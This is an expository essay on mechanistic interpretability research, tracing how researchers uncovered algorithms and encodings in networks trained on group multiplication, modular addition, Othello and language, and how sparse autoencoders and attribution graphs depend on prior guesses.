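The most ambitious generalisation was to groups. A group is a collection of actions that can follow one another and be undone, such as the rotations of a polygon or the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to take two actions from a group and output the result of doing one after the other. Addition modulo 113 is one case of this task. They used representation theory to extend the Fourier algorithm to all finite groups.

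A representation assigns a matrix to every member of the group, so that multiplying two matrices has the same effect as combining the two actions. If ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*, and *c*⁻¹ is the action that undoes *c*, the proposed score for an answer *c* is

$$\operatorname{tr}\left[\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right]$$

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If *c* is the right answer, the three actions cancel out and the trace is as large as it can be. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which is twice the Fourier score.

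The evidence for this idea looked good. In a network trained on five-card shuffles, the traces from just two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Ablating the rest made no difference to the error. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, exactly the number that the two representations require. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks consistently learn this algorithm, though the representations they use vary between training runs.

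### Shuffling cards without matrices

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) copied the set-up exactly but came to a different conclusion. They found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

Their simplest example uses even and odd shuffles, which are those that take an even or odd number of swaps to produce. One neuron they describe adds 1 if the left shuffle is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd, and does the reverse for the right shuffle. After ReLU, it is active only when the left shuffle is even and the right one is odd, in which case the combined shuffle is odd.

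Most of the other neurons do something similar with positions. Suppose the network has to compute whether two shuffles together take the card in position 1 to position 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some position, and the second moves the card in some position to position 5. The shuffles together take card 1 to position 5 if these two positions are the same. A neuron can check this by giving the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first shuffle and the opposite values for the second, so that the two values add up to zero exactly when the positions match. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so one neuron outputs zero for some mismatches too, but a second neuron with the signs reversed gives a positive output for those.

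All the shuffles that move the card in position 1 to a particular position form a coset. Knowing which of the 25 pairs of starting and final positions occur in a shuffle is enough to identify it. Stander and colleagues found neurons for many kinds of coset, some much harder to picture than these.

The team started with the tools of the earlier work and soon noticed that parts of the network concentrated on particular representations, as Chughtai's team had reported. They saw the cosets only when somebody plotted a histogram of one neuron's activations before ReLU. The values fell into a few narrow groups that corresponded to the cosets of a subgroup with 20 members. The contributions section of the preprint, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), credits Dashiell Stander with the initial discovery. The researchers then checked every neuron against all 156 subgroups of the five-card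 shuffles, and against all 1,455 for six cards. The vast majority of neurons took almost constant values on each coset of at least one subgroup.

The team tested the idea by changing the network in ways that should matter only if it was right. Accuracy fell from almost 100% to zero when they reversed the sign of one shuffle's contribution, which stops the values from cancelling, but stayed at 100% when they reversed both signs, which preserves the cancellation. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value function. This should help if the idea was right, because a neuron would then be inactive only when the values cancelled, and the error did fall. A network that multiplied matrices would probably not improve when its non-linear function was replaced.

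Most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts, which is why it looked so convincing. Stander and colleagues prove that if a network counts how many cosets two shuffles share, its scores will correlate with the traces of the matching representation. The earlier team's tests mostly mirrored the ones that had worked for modular addition. They were good tests of whether the network had something to do with representations, but much weaker tests of whether it multiplied the matrices.

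Nanda was confident in this guess, but later work overturned it. He seems to have taken the correction well. Stander and colleagues thank him for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

The paper that introduced grokking, published a year before Chughtai's, already contained a hint of the right answer. The figure in which Power and colleagues showed the ring for modular addition also has a plot for five-card shuffles, where the points form clusters and the caption identifies each cluster as a coset. The Fourier algorithm made representations the natural thing to look for, which probably made this plot easier to overlook.

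I don't think this shows that the guess did more harm than good. It led both teams to the right branch of mathematics, and Stander's team used a Fourier transform for groups in its analysis. The problem was treating a match with the expected pattern as confirmation of the whole algorithm.

Even the coset account was incomplete. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, described structure in these networks that both teams had missed, and took a step towards combining the two explanations. They also set a stricter standard by turning explanations into proofs that a network gets at least a certain share of answers right. Although the task of combining five-card shuffles is simple to state, their account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks they trained on it. They could not get any useful guarantee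 from the earlier explanations alone.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Even for modular addition, other networks use the circle differently. In 2023, *The Clock and the Pizza*, by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, named Nanda's algorithm the "Clock" and described a second one, the "Pizza". Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. The Clock then adds the angles by multiplying sines and cosines. The Pizza's next step is to average the two points, which is much easier for a network than multiplication.

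The average of the two points is their midpoint. Modulo 7, the pairs 5 and 4, 3 and 6, and 0 and 2 all have the sum 2, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Pairs with a different sum have midpoints on a different line. The network can therefore find the answer by identifying which line, or thin slice of the pizza, contains the midpoint.

The method has a weakness when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. For 5 and 4, the midpoint is 0.90 of the way from the centre to the edge, but for 3 and 6 it is only 0.22. The score for an answer *c* at a single frequency is roughly

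$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The second part is the same as in the Clock. The first part depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are, which doesn't matter in the Clock. Using several frequencies can compensate when *a* and *b* are opposite at one of them, because they usually aren't opposite at the others.

Researchers can therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the scores depend on *a* − *b*. Without that check, someone who saw a circle in the embedding and cosines in the output could easily conclude that the network had learned the Clock algorithm. Zhong's team found that small changes in how a network is built or trained can determine which algorithm it learns, and that some networks run both at once or do something more complicated.

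Once again, an earlier paper contained a hint. In May 2022, Liu and colleagues used the phrase "pizza slice" for regions where their toy network's decoder gives the same answer. They mentioned these regions as a limitation of their theory, because two midpoints can be some distance apart and still be in the same slice. This was before Nanda's algorithm had a name, or at least before most people had heard of it, so the later idea was not simply a variation on the Clock.

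A network with one layer of neurons and no attention may use every available frequency for modular addition, while a one-layer transformer uses far fewer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes that, despite this difference, all such networks carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In this algorithm, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in all the sets.

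The sets are approximate cosets, so this explanation adapts an idea from the dispute over card shuffles to modular addition. The cosets have to be approximate because a prime modulus such as 113 has no useful subgroups, and so no useful exact cosets. Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two now depends partly on how detailed a description one wants. Knowing which of them a network uses would still help someone predict which sums it will get wrong when damaged.

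### Arithmetic in language models

In 2024 Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found parts of the Fourier algorithm in language models. There was less reason to expect it there, because these models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that a few frequencies account for much of how such models represent numbers. High frequencies help determine, for example, whether the answer is odd or even, which is addition modulo 2, while low frequencies, whose waves repeat only over a wide range of numbers, help with its rough size.

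The model seems to get these waves from its general training. When the researchers trained a model from scratch on addition alone, it used only the low frequencies and was less accurate. Giving it number embeddings from a pretrained model fixed the problem. A toy network trained only on the task of interest may therefore learn it differently from a model trained on a large part of the internet.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a repeating circle with a straight line that tracks size. Their helix uses circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit the decimal system. When they replaced activations with values calculated from the fitted helix, the models still did much of their addition correctly, so the helix captures information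 that the models use to add. Other researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle.

The earlier work helped by suggesting which encoding to try. A weighted sum fitted only to the size of a number would have found the line and missed the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark also argue that the models add with a version of the Clock, turning the helices for *a* and *b* into one for *a* + *b*. They have causal evidence that particular neurons and attention heads take part in the addition, but they didn't isolate the exact operations that combine the two helices. The evidence for the helix is considerably stronger than the evidence for the algorithm, also because the Clock and the Pizza start from the same circles, so finding the helix doesn't show which one a model uses.

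## How the board inside Othello-GPT was found

Researchers studying modular addition mostly agreed that networks place numbers on a circle, but disagreed about what the networks do next. With Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, the first disagreement was about the encoding. The team that built it guessed correctly that it would keep track of the board, but described the board in slightly the wrong terms and concluded that the encoding was complicated. In 2023 Neel Nanda found a much simpler encoding. He also published an account of the project based on his notes, so the discovery is unusually well documented.

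### A network that never saw a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore affect squares some distance away, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

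In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are filled at the start. Nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board. The main version trained on 20 million games in which a program picked each move at random from the legal ones, so the model learned to make legal moves rather than good ones.

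On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that the network had not memorised games, the team picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate on sequences it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

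People were arguing at the time about whether language models learn only surface statistics, meaning correlations between tokens, or also represent whatever produces the text. In Othello, the question becomes whether the network represents the board. An earlier study of chess had suggested that a transformer trained on lists of moves tracks the position, but had not examined how. Li's team therefore started with a definite guess about which variable the network represented, namely the state of the board.

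### Black, white or empty

For each of the 64 squares, the team trained a probe to predict from the network's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. The labels were easy to supply because a short program can work out the board from the moves.

Linear probes did badly, with a lowest error rate in any layer of 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% they achieved on a network with random weights. The team then tried non-linear probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer. The error rate fell to 1.7% on the trained network but stayed above 25% on the random one, so the non-linear probes' accuracy depended on something the network had learned.

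A flexible probe might still compute the board from simpler information, so Li and colleagues tested whether the network used what the probe had found. They chose one disc in a position to change, say from white to black. They used gradient descent to adjust the network's activations until the probe classified the disc as black, and repeated this in each of the later layers, which otherwise tended to restore the original colour. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

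After the intervention, the network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. By the same standard, it would have made 2.68 errors without the intervention. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network used some representation of the board to choose its moves. The paper concludes that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

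### Nanda's two and a half days

Nanda recalls in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that this result seemed wrong to him, because he thought anyone who really understood a network's internals should be able to read and change them with simpler tools. His best guess was that networks represent features as directions, because they consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can easily read off any combination of directions.

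This left him with two explanations for the linear probes' failure. The network might store the board non-linearly, or it might store some simpler features linearly, with the non-linear probe computing the colours from those. Nanda leaned towards the second explanation but considered the successful intervention moderate evidence for the first. He later learned that Chris Olah's prediction had matched the second explanation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had expected the representation to be non-linear.

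Nanda began with a guess about the encoding, but he had no idea what the simpler features might be and no clear next step. His main idea was to take apart one of the team's non-linear probes, which sounded tedious, so he started trying things. He knew nothing about Othello and spent up to an hour playing against a computer. He measured how much each layer contributed directly to the scores for the moves, and looked at what the attention heads attended to. Some heads attended only to every other move, which was the first clue, though he did not notice it at the time.

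He then used patching, which works best with two almost identical inputs. Changing a move in the middle of a game would change everything after it, so he took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and replaced only the last, H0, with G0 (his row numbers start at zero). This made C0, which had been a legal next move, illegal. He patched activations from the original run into the altered one to see which restored the score for C0.

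A few layers of neurons mattered far more than the rest. When Nanda patched neurons one at a time, neuron 1393 in layer 5 (L5N1393) recovered 75% of the effect by itself. Replacing any one neuron in the original run did little damage, so no single neuron was necessary. But Nanda found the result striking enough to drop everything else and try to understand L5N1393.

He ran the network on 50 games, about 3,000 positions, and picked out the 30 in which the neuron was most active. He averaged these boards by whether each square was occupied, by the colour of its disc, and by colour with black and white swapped on alternate turns. The third average showed clearly that D1 held a disc belonging to the player who had just moved, and E2 held one belonging to the player about to move.

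In Othello, a player with a disc on E2 can trap an opponent's disc on D1 by playing at C0, because the three squares lie on a diagonal. So L5N1393 responds to one of the patterns that make C0 a legal move, whichever colour is to play.

Nanda does not recall exactly how he thought of swapping the colours. He thinks he combined the observation that the neuron was active on alternate moves, odd in some games and even in others, with the observation that some of the top positions had black on D1 and white on E2 while others had the reverse. He looked at a few more neurons and found some that also made sense only with the colours swapped. Then he wrote down the idea that linear probes might fail because the game is turn-based. If the network stored whose disc was on a square rather than its colour, a probe trained on every turn with colour labels would have to fit two opposite codes.

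Nanda would normally have checked more neurons first, but he was late for work and decided to train a linear probe right away. He trained one probe on positions with black to play and another on positions with white to play, which was easier to program than swapping the labels. Both were nearly perfect. The probe for black's turns also worked fairly well on white's turns once he swapped the meanings of its outputs, though it was less accurate in the corners. He had been thinking in terms of the next and previous player, and Olah later suggested "mine" and "theirs" as a cleaner description. The core results took about 20 hours.

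Even Nanda's own two accounts, both written soon after he did the work, differ on whether he got the idea from one neuron or from a general pattern. In the detailed account, he finds L5N1393 by patching and then notices that it is active on alternate moves. In his summary of the results, he first notices several neurons behaving this way and comes across L5N1393 while looking into them. The detailed account is probably closer to what happened because it follows his notes, although he calls it somewhat stylised.

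### Why a simple encoding looked complicated

The linear probes failed for a reason that can be explained with a little math. Suppose the network stores a number *m* for an occupied square, which is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and a number *t*, which is 1 when black is to play and −1 when white is.

| To play | Disc belongs to | *m* | *t* | Colour of disc |
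|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | 1 | 1 | Black |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | Black |
| Black | Opponent | −1 | 1 | White |
| White | Player to move | 1 | −1 | White |

A linear probe for colour has to find a weighted sum that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

$$\alpha m + \beta t + \gamma$$

Adding the sums for the two rows with black discs cancels the terms in *m* and *t* and leaves 2γ, so γ must be positive. The sums for the two rows with white discs also add up to 2γ, so γ must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions, even though the network stores everything needed to work out the colour.

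Working out the colour requires the product of *m* and *t*, which a probe with a hidden layer can compute. Nanda suspects that the non-linear probe had learned to compute this product. If so, the network's encoding was linear and the probe added the non-linear step.

Judging by their error rate, the linear probes had probably learned which squares were empty and not much else. Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is. The board starts with four discs and gains one with every move, so slightly more than half the squares are occupied on average over a game. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong about 26% of the time, and the linear probes did only a little better.

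A linear probe can fail because the information is missing, because the network stores it non-linearly, or because the researcher chose the wrong labels. Li's team ruled out the first explanation with the non-linear probe and the intervention, but these could not distinguish between the other two. The non-linear probe's success also gave the team less reason to question the labels. A method without labels would have avoided this mistake, though such methods make their own assumptions about the encoding.

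Black and white were sensible labels for a person to choose, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert them to "mine" and "theirs". But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, use the case to warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

Wattenberg contributed an example to that paper that complicates the lesson. In it, a network that calculates gravity has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron encodes distance non-linearly, but it linearly encodes squared distance, which is the quantity gravity depends on. Since a different choice of variable can make an encoding linear, a successful linear probe doesn't by itself show which variable the network uses. The case for "mine" and "theirs" also rests on how the neurons and attention heads behave.

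### Which part was a guess

Nanda thought of "mine" and "theirs" as the variable after seeing when neuron L5N1393 was active, and there is no sign that anyone had proposed it for this network before. He and Olah had already guessed the encoding. Training the new probe was a real test of the variable and the encoding together, because Nanda had written down the idea first and the probe could easily have failed. By the definitions used for the other cases, the finding is bottom-up about the variable and hypothesis-driven about the encoding.

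The assumption that networks use linear representations gave Nanda a reason to doubt a result that had good causal evidence behind it. The assumption did not lead him to the neuron, but it let him see the alternating colours as more than a curious fact about one neuron. They suggested why the linear probes had failed and what to try next.

The outcome partly supports the view that a search needs a prior concept. Nanda could make sense of the neuron only by averaging boards, and he knew from Li's team that the board was somewhere in the network. Someone who did not know that the tokens stood for squares would have had 30 lists of moves with nothing obvious in common. But the concept Nanda took from Li's team was slightly wrong. It was close enough to start from, and he corrected it by looking at the network.

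Somebody could have worked out the right labels from the rules. If you swap the colours of all the discs, black's legal moves become white's, so a network that predicts moves for both players can use the same calculation for each if it represents discs by owner rather than colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) calls this the more natural choice for that reason, and Nanda also found it natural in hindsight. Li's team still chose colours, although they knew the rules and had thought carefully about the task, which suggests that people may miss an easily derived idea until they see a reason to look for it.

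Nanda thinks he was lucky that the project went so well, and he warns against generalising from it. He chose arbitrarily which move to change, but he may not have needed much luck. Later work found hundreds of neurons that detect similar patterns, and another starting point could well have led him to one of those.

### What became visible with the right labels

Nanda's interventions were the weakest part of his original work. He had tried only a few examples, and some needed adjustment before they worked. His paper with Lee and Wattenberg tested the interventions systematically. Wattenberg had expected a non-linear representation, and he helped write the paper that corrected this view. According to the author contributions, Nanda discovered the encoding and the simple intervention, and Lee performed all the paper's experiments.

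With the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes with colour labels and 98.7% for the earlier non-linear probes. The researchers turned an opponent's disc into the current player's by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the gradient-based method. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors per position.

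Several details of the network now made more sense. Nanda had already seen that some attention heads draw only on the current player's moves and others only on the opponent's, but he had not realised what this meant. The first layer's heads also copy information about which squares have been played. A probe's accuracy at detecting whether a square was empty rose from 76.8% before this step to 98.9% immediately after it.

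Lee found that the network also represents which discs have just changed colour. The paper calls this unexpected. A person updating the board after each move would need that information, but this transformer can't update the board that way. It has only eight layers, and each layer processes all the moves at once, so the network can't calculate each board from the previous one for 60 moves in a row. Lee must have thought of the variable before training a probe for it, so the surprise was that the probe worked.

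From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. This was harder to explain if the network works out the board first and then uses it to find legal moves. As the board fills up, most of the empty squares become legal moves, so a rough rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the board inside the network still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network may use more than one method at the same time.

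*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the directions that a probe had found for each square, then trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance level for three options, so the network does not seem to have a second linear copy of the board at that point. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) questions the original use of a separate probe for every square, which ignores the fact that squares and colours are distinct concepts. It finds structure that the separate directions share. The current labels may therefore be right for each square but miss some of how the squares are related.

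### Many local rules

Finding the encoding did not explain how the network works out who owns each disc. In 2024 Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager investigated this in a training programme where Nanda was the mentor. Their best guess was that the network uses many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board.

One neuron in an early layer follows such a rule. If a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, but it doesn't depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so later layers sometimes have to correct its mistakes. It also applies only to those squares, although the same reasoning would work anywhere on the board.

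Another group of neurons computes the legal moves from the board. Othello has 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, such as the diagonal that L5N1393 detects. Each of 610 neurons indicates almost perfectly whether at least one pattern from a particular set is present. Neurons in three layers covered about three-quarters of the patterns. Removing one of these neurons in the middle layers usually changed the probability of the relevant move by only a percentage point or two. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which helps because edge and corner squares are rarely legal early on.

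The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a short general algorithm. It isn't obvious what such an algorithm would look like in a transformer. One commenter pointed out that the network has to rely on partial results because it can't build on finished boards from earlier moves. The network would also have to repeat even a general rule for every square, so such a rule might be no more efficient than many local rules.

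These findings also depended on the corrected labels. The researchers could see the rule for A4 only by watching the output of a probe for "theirs" change from layer to layer.

### Whether this counts as a model of the game

Othello-GPT remains the best-known example of a network that has learned a "world model", according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). "World model" can mean that the network represents the state of the board, or that it has learned the rules in some general form. There is much better evidence that it represents the board than that it has learned the rules in this way.

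Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, claimed considerably stronger evidence than earlier papers provided. They worried that probes can pick up spurious correlations, so they compared networks with one another instead. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for a linear transformation that would turn one model's activations into another's. Many pairs matched closely, including GPT-2 and BART, which have quite different designs but reached a similarity of 93.1%.

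This comparison avoids the problem of choosing labels, but it is weaker evidence for a board than the paper suggests. Two networks could match because they had learned the same rough rules. The models compared had also been trained on only 20,000 games, and GPT-2 and BART still predicted an illegal move about 27% and 32% of the time, so what they shared was not an accurate grasp of the game. After training on the full set of random games, all seven models had error rates below 0.1% when predicting one move, but between about 3% and 6% when predicting two moves in a row.

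Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion by testing how a trained network learns something new. They gave each distinct board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small sample of these labels, and checked its answers on other positions. If the network relies on the board, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different answers. This test has the advantage of not depending on whether the discs are described as black or as "mine".

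The transformer scored 0.703 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike, but a network with no Othello training scored 0.708. The transformer scored 0.624 for telling different boards apart, well below the untrained network's 0.843. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network of another design, Mamba, to reconstruct the board. Its answers often contained mistakes but still implied the correct set of legal moves. The researchers suggest that such networks recover "enough of" the board to determine which moves are legal, and group together boards that allow the same moves.

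They found a more dramatic example in physics. A transformer trained on simulated planets predicted their positions almost perfectly. They trained it further to predict the gravitational forces, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. The search produced a different, nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems, rather than Newton's law.

The Othello scores do not contradict the probes, because a network can store the board without using it to learn a new task from a few examples. Random labels also make the test hard, since two boards that differ by one disc may have opposite labels, but a network that stores each square separately is likely to represent them similarly. The poor score on identical boards is harder to dismiss. Together with the local rules, it suggests that Othello-GPT's board is a useful intermediate result for predicting legal moves, rather than a general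 understanding of the game that the network can apply to any task.

*MetaOthello* (2026) studied transformers trained on games played under more than one set of rules. The transformers represented the board the same way for different versions of the game, and a small separate feature determined which rules to apply when the versions conflicted. A researcher who tested such a network only on positions where the rules agree would find an accurate representation of the board and correct predictions, but would learn very little about that feature.

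## Whether unsupervised methods remove the need for a guess

A probe needs labels, and Li's team missed Othello-GPT's simple encoding because they had labelled the discs black and white. Researchers can apply unsupervised methods to a network's activations without any labels, then try to interpret the patterns they find. If such a method worked perfectly, nobody would have to guess the variable in advance.

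The sparse autoencoder, the best-known unsupervised method in interpretability, rests on a guess about how networks encode features. Its inventors assumed that networks store them in superposition.

### More features than neurons

Superposition is the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. At first, this was only the *Zoom In* team's interpretation of what it saw in an image classifier. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea in small, artificial networks whose features the researchers chose themselves. According to the paper's author contributions, Chris Olah suggested the toy model and Nelson Elhage ran the experiments.

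The toy network receives a list *x* of made-up features, most of which are zero at any given time. It compresses them into a shorter list *h* and then tries to reconstruct the original:

$$h = Wx \qquad\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column of *W* is the direction for one feature, and *b* is a list of constants. When many features are active at once, the network stores only as many features as *h* has numbers and ignores the rest. It stores more than that when active features are rare.

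For example, five features fit into two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, then with suitably scaled weights the five readings are 1.45, 0.45, −1.17, −1.17 and 0.45. The constants subtract 0.45 from each, ReLU turns the negative results into zeros, and the network recovers the input exactly. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, both come out as zero, and feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, comes out as 0.45. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are rarely active together.

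The toy model confirmed a guess the team already had, but the regular shapes seem to have been a discovery. The author contributions credit Elhage and Nicholas Schiefer with finding them. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) later trained similar networks on 1,000 features. The length of each feature's direction was close to either 1 or 0 after training, so the networks mostly either stored a feature properly or left it out, and more frequent features were more likely to be stored. Changing the weight decay changed the amount of superposition.

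These experiments show that networks can use superposition and that it helps them under certain conditions. They are weaker evidence about language models, because nobody knows the true features of those models.

### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the superposition hypothesis to search for features. Superposition helps only when few features are active at once, so they reasoned that they might recover the features by looking for a set of directions from which each activation vector can be reproduced by adding just a few. Mathematicians already knew this problem as sparse dictionary learning.

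Anthropic's researchers worked on the same idea independently, after first trying to train networks that had no superposition and whose neurons would each have one meaning (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*). They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

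A network can have a lower error with a neuron that has two meanings than with a neuron that has one. Suppose four equally common features each predict a different next token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for feature A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, so its average error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and its error is ln 2, or about 0.69. So the team's guess that superposition caused such neurons was only partly right.

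They turned to taking apart networks that were already trained. A sparse autoencoder reads an activation vector *x* and calculates a strength $f_i$ for each feature in a long list. It then tries to rebuild *x* by adding up the features' directions $d_i$ in those amounts:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that calculate the strengths, to minimise

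$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, the same kind that made the sentiment neuron stand out. The strengths can't be negative, so the description of an activation vector with the lowest loss uses few features. The researcher sets λ, which determines how much accuracy to give up to use fewer features.

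This objective doesn't specify any variable, such as sentiment or a game board, but it does assume that the network encodes features as fixed directions, combines them by adding, and has only a few active at once. The researcher also decides how many features the list can hold.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely. They avoided some more powerful forms of dictionary learning because these might recover features that the network itself cannot read.

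### Three kinds of base64

Base64 is a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and two other symbols, and it is common in web pages and code. Bricken's team found one feature that responded to base64 when their list had 512 features, three when it had 4,096, and many more when it had 16,384.

Anthropic had already found a base64 neuron in an earlier model, so finding a base64 feature was no surprise. The feature turned up so reliably that the team used its presence to check that an autoencoder had trained properly. But the team was surprised when the feature split into three, which at first looked like a fault in the method.

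One of the three features responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The digit feature made more sense once the team considered how the model's vocabulary divides text. Two digits in a row normally form a single token, so a single-digit token indicates that the next token is not a digit, and the feature adjusted the predictions accordingly.

The third feature followed no obvious rule. The clue was that it responded particularly strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row. Someone then decoded the strings that activated each of the three features most strongly. The strings for the third feature contained readable text, while the strings for the other two did not. The small network had learned to distinguish base64 that encodes text from other base64.

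This is a good bottom-up finding about the variable, since it would be odd to train a probe for this distinction without some reason to suspect it. But the autoencoder produced only a direction and a list of examples. A person had to recognise the token, know that base64 can encode text, and think to decode the rest. Someone who knew less about computers might have kept treating the feature as a fault.

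### Circles and rhymes

In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that don't fit on a single line. They grouped an autoencoder's directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations using one group at a time, and checked whether the result had a shape that could not be broken down into separate one-dimensional features. Some groups produced circles, with the days of the week or the months of the year in order around them. When the team moved an activation to another point on the circle, the model's answers to questions such as "Which day is two days after Monday?" often changed to match.

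The search did not require anyone to think of weekdays, so the variable came from the observations. The circular form was less of a surprise, because Engels and colleagues were looking for features with more than one dimension. Two of them, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark, had also worked on the 2022 paper that found circles in networks trained on modular addition, so they knew what a circle in a network might be for.

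Attribution graphs produced the clearest case of researchers finding something they did not expect. An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrives at one output. To build one, researchers replace parts of the model with a dictionary of features similar to a sparse autoencoder's, then calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the next token.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study, among other things, how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The model might write the second line word by word and find a rhyme only at the end, or it might choose the rhyme first. Anthropic has said that the team set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. In one example, though, the first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were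 active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

So the researchers had a hypothesis and the method refuted it, which is some evidence against the worry that people find only what they expect. But they already had the concept of planning, since they had to know what it would look like to set out to show that it was absent. The features were also easy to interpret, because each responded to a word and promoted that same word.

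### Who names the features

Most features take more work to interpret than "rabbit". In a study by Bricken and colleagues, team member Adam Jermyn scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of each one's activity, because many neurons appear to have a single meaning if one sees only the strongest examples. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Anything above 8 seemed fairly interpretable, and 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

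The team also had Claude do some of the labelling. Claude wrote an explanation of a feature from examples, then used only that explanation to predict the feature's activity on new text. In another test, a model used explanations to judge whether a feature or neuron would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

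These tests show that people and language models can describe the features much better than they can describe neurons. A feature that mattered to the network but matched no concept that Jermyn or Claude had would not score highly. Bricken and colleagues also looked for a simple number to measure whether an autoencoder was working, but found none they trusted, so they relied partly on whether its features seemed interpretable. Human concepts therefore influenced which autoencoders the team built, before anyone labelled a particular feature.

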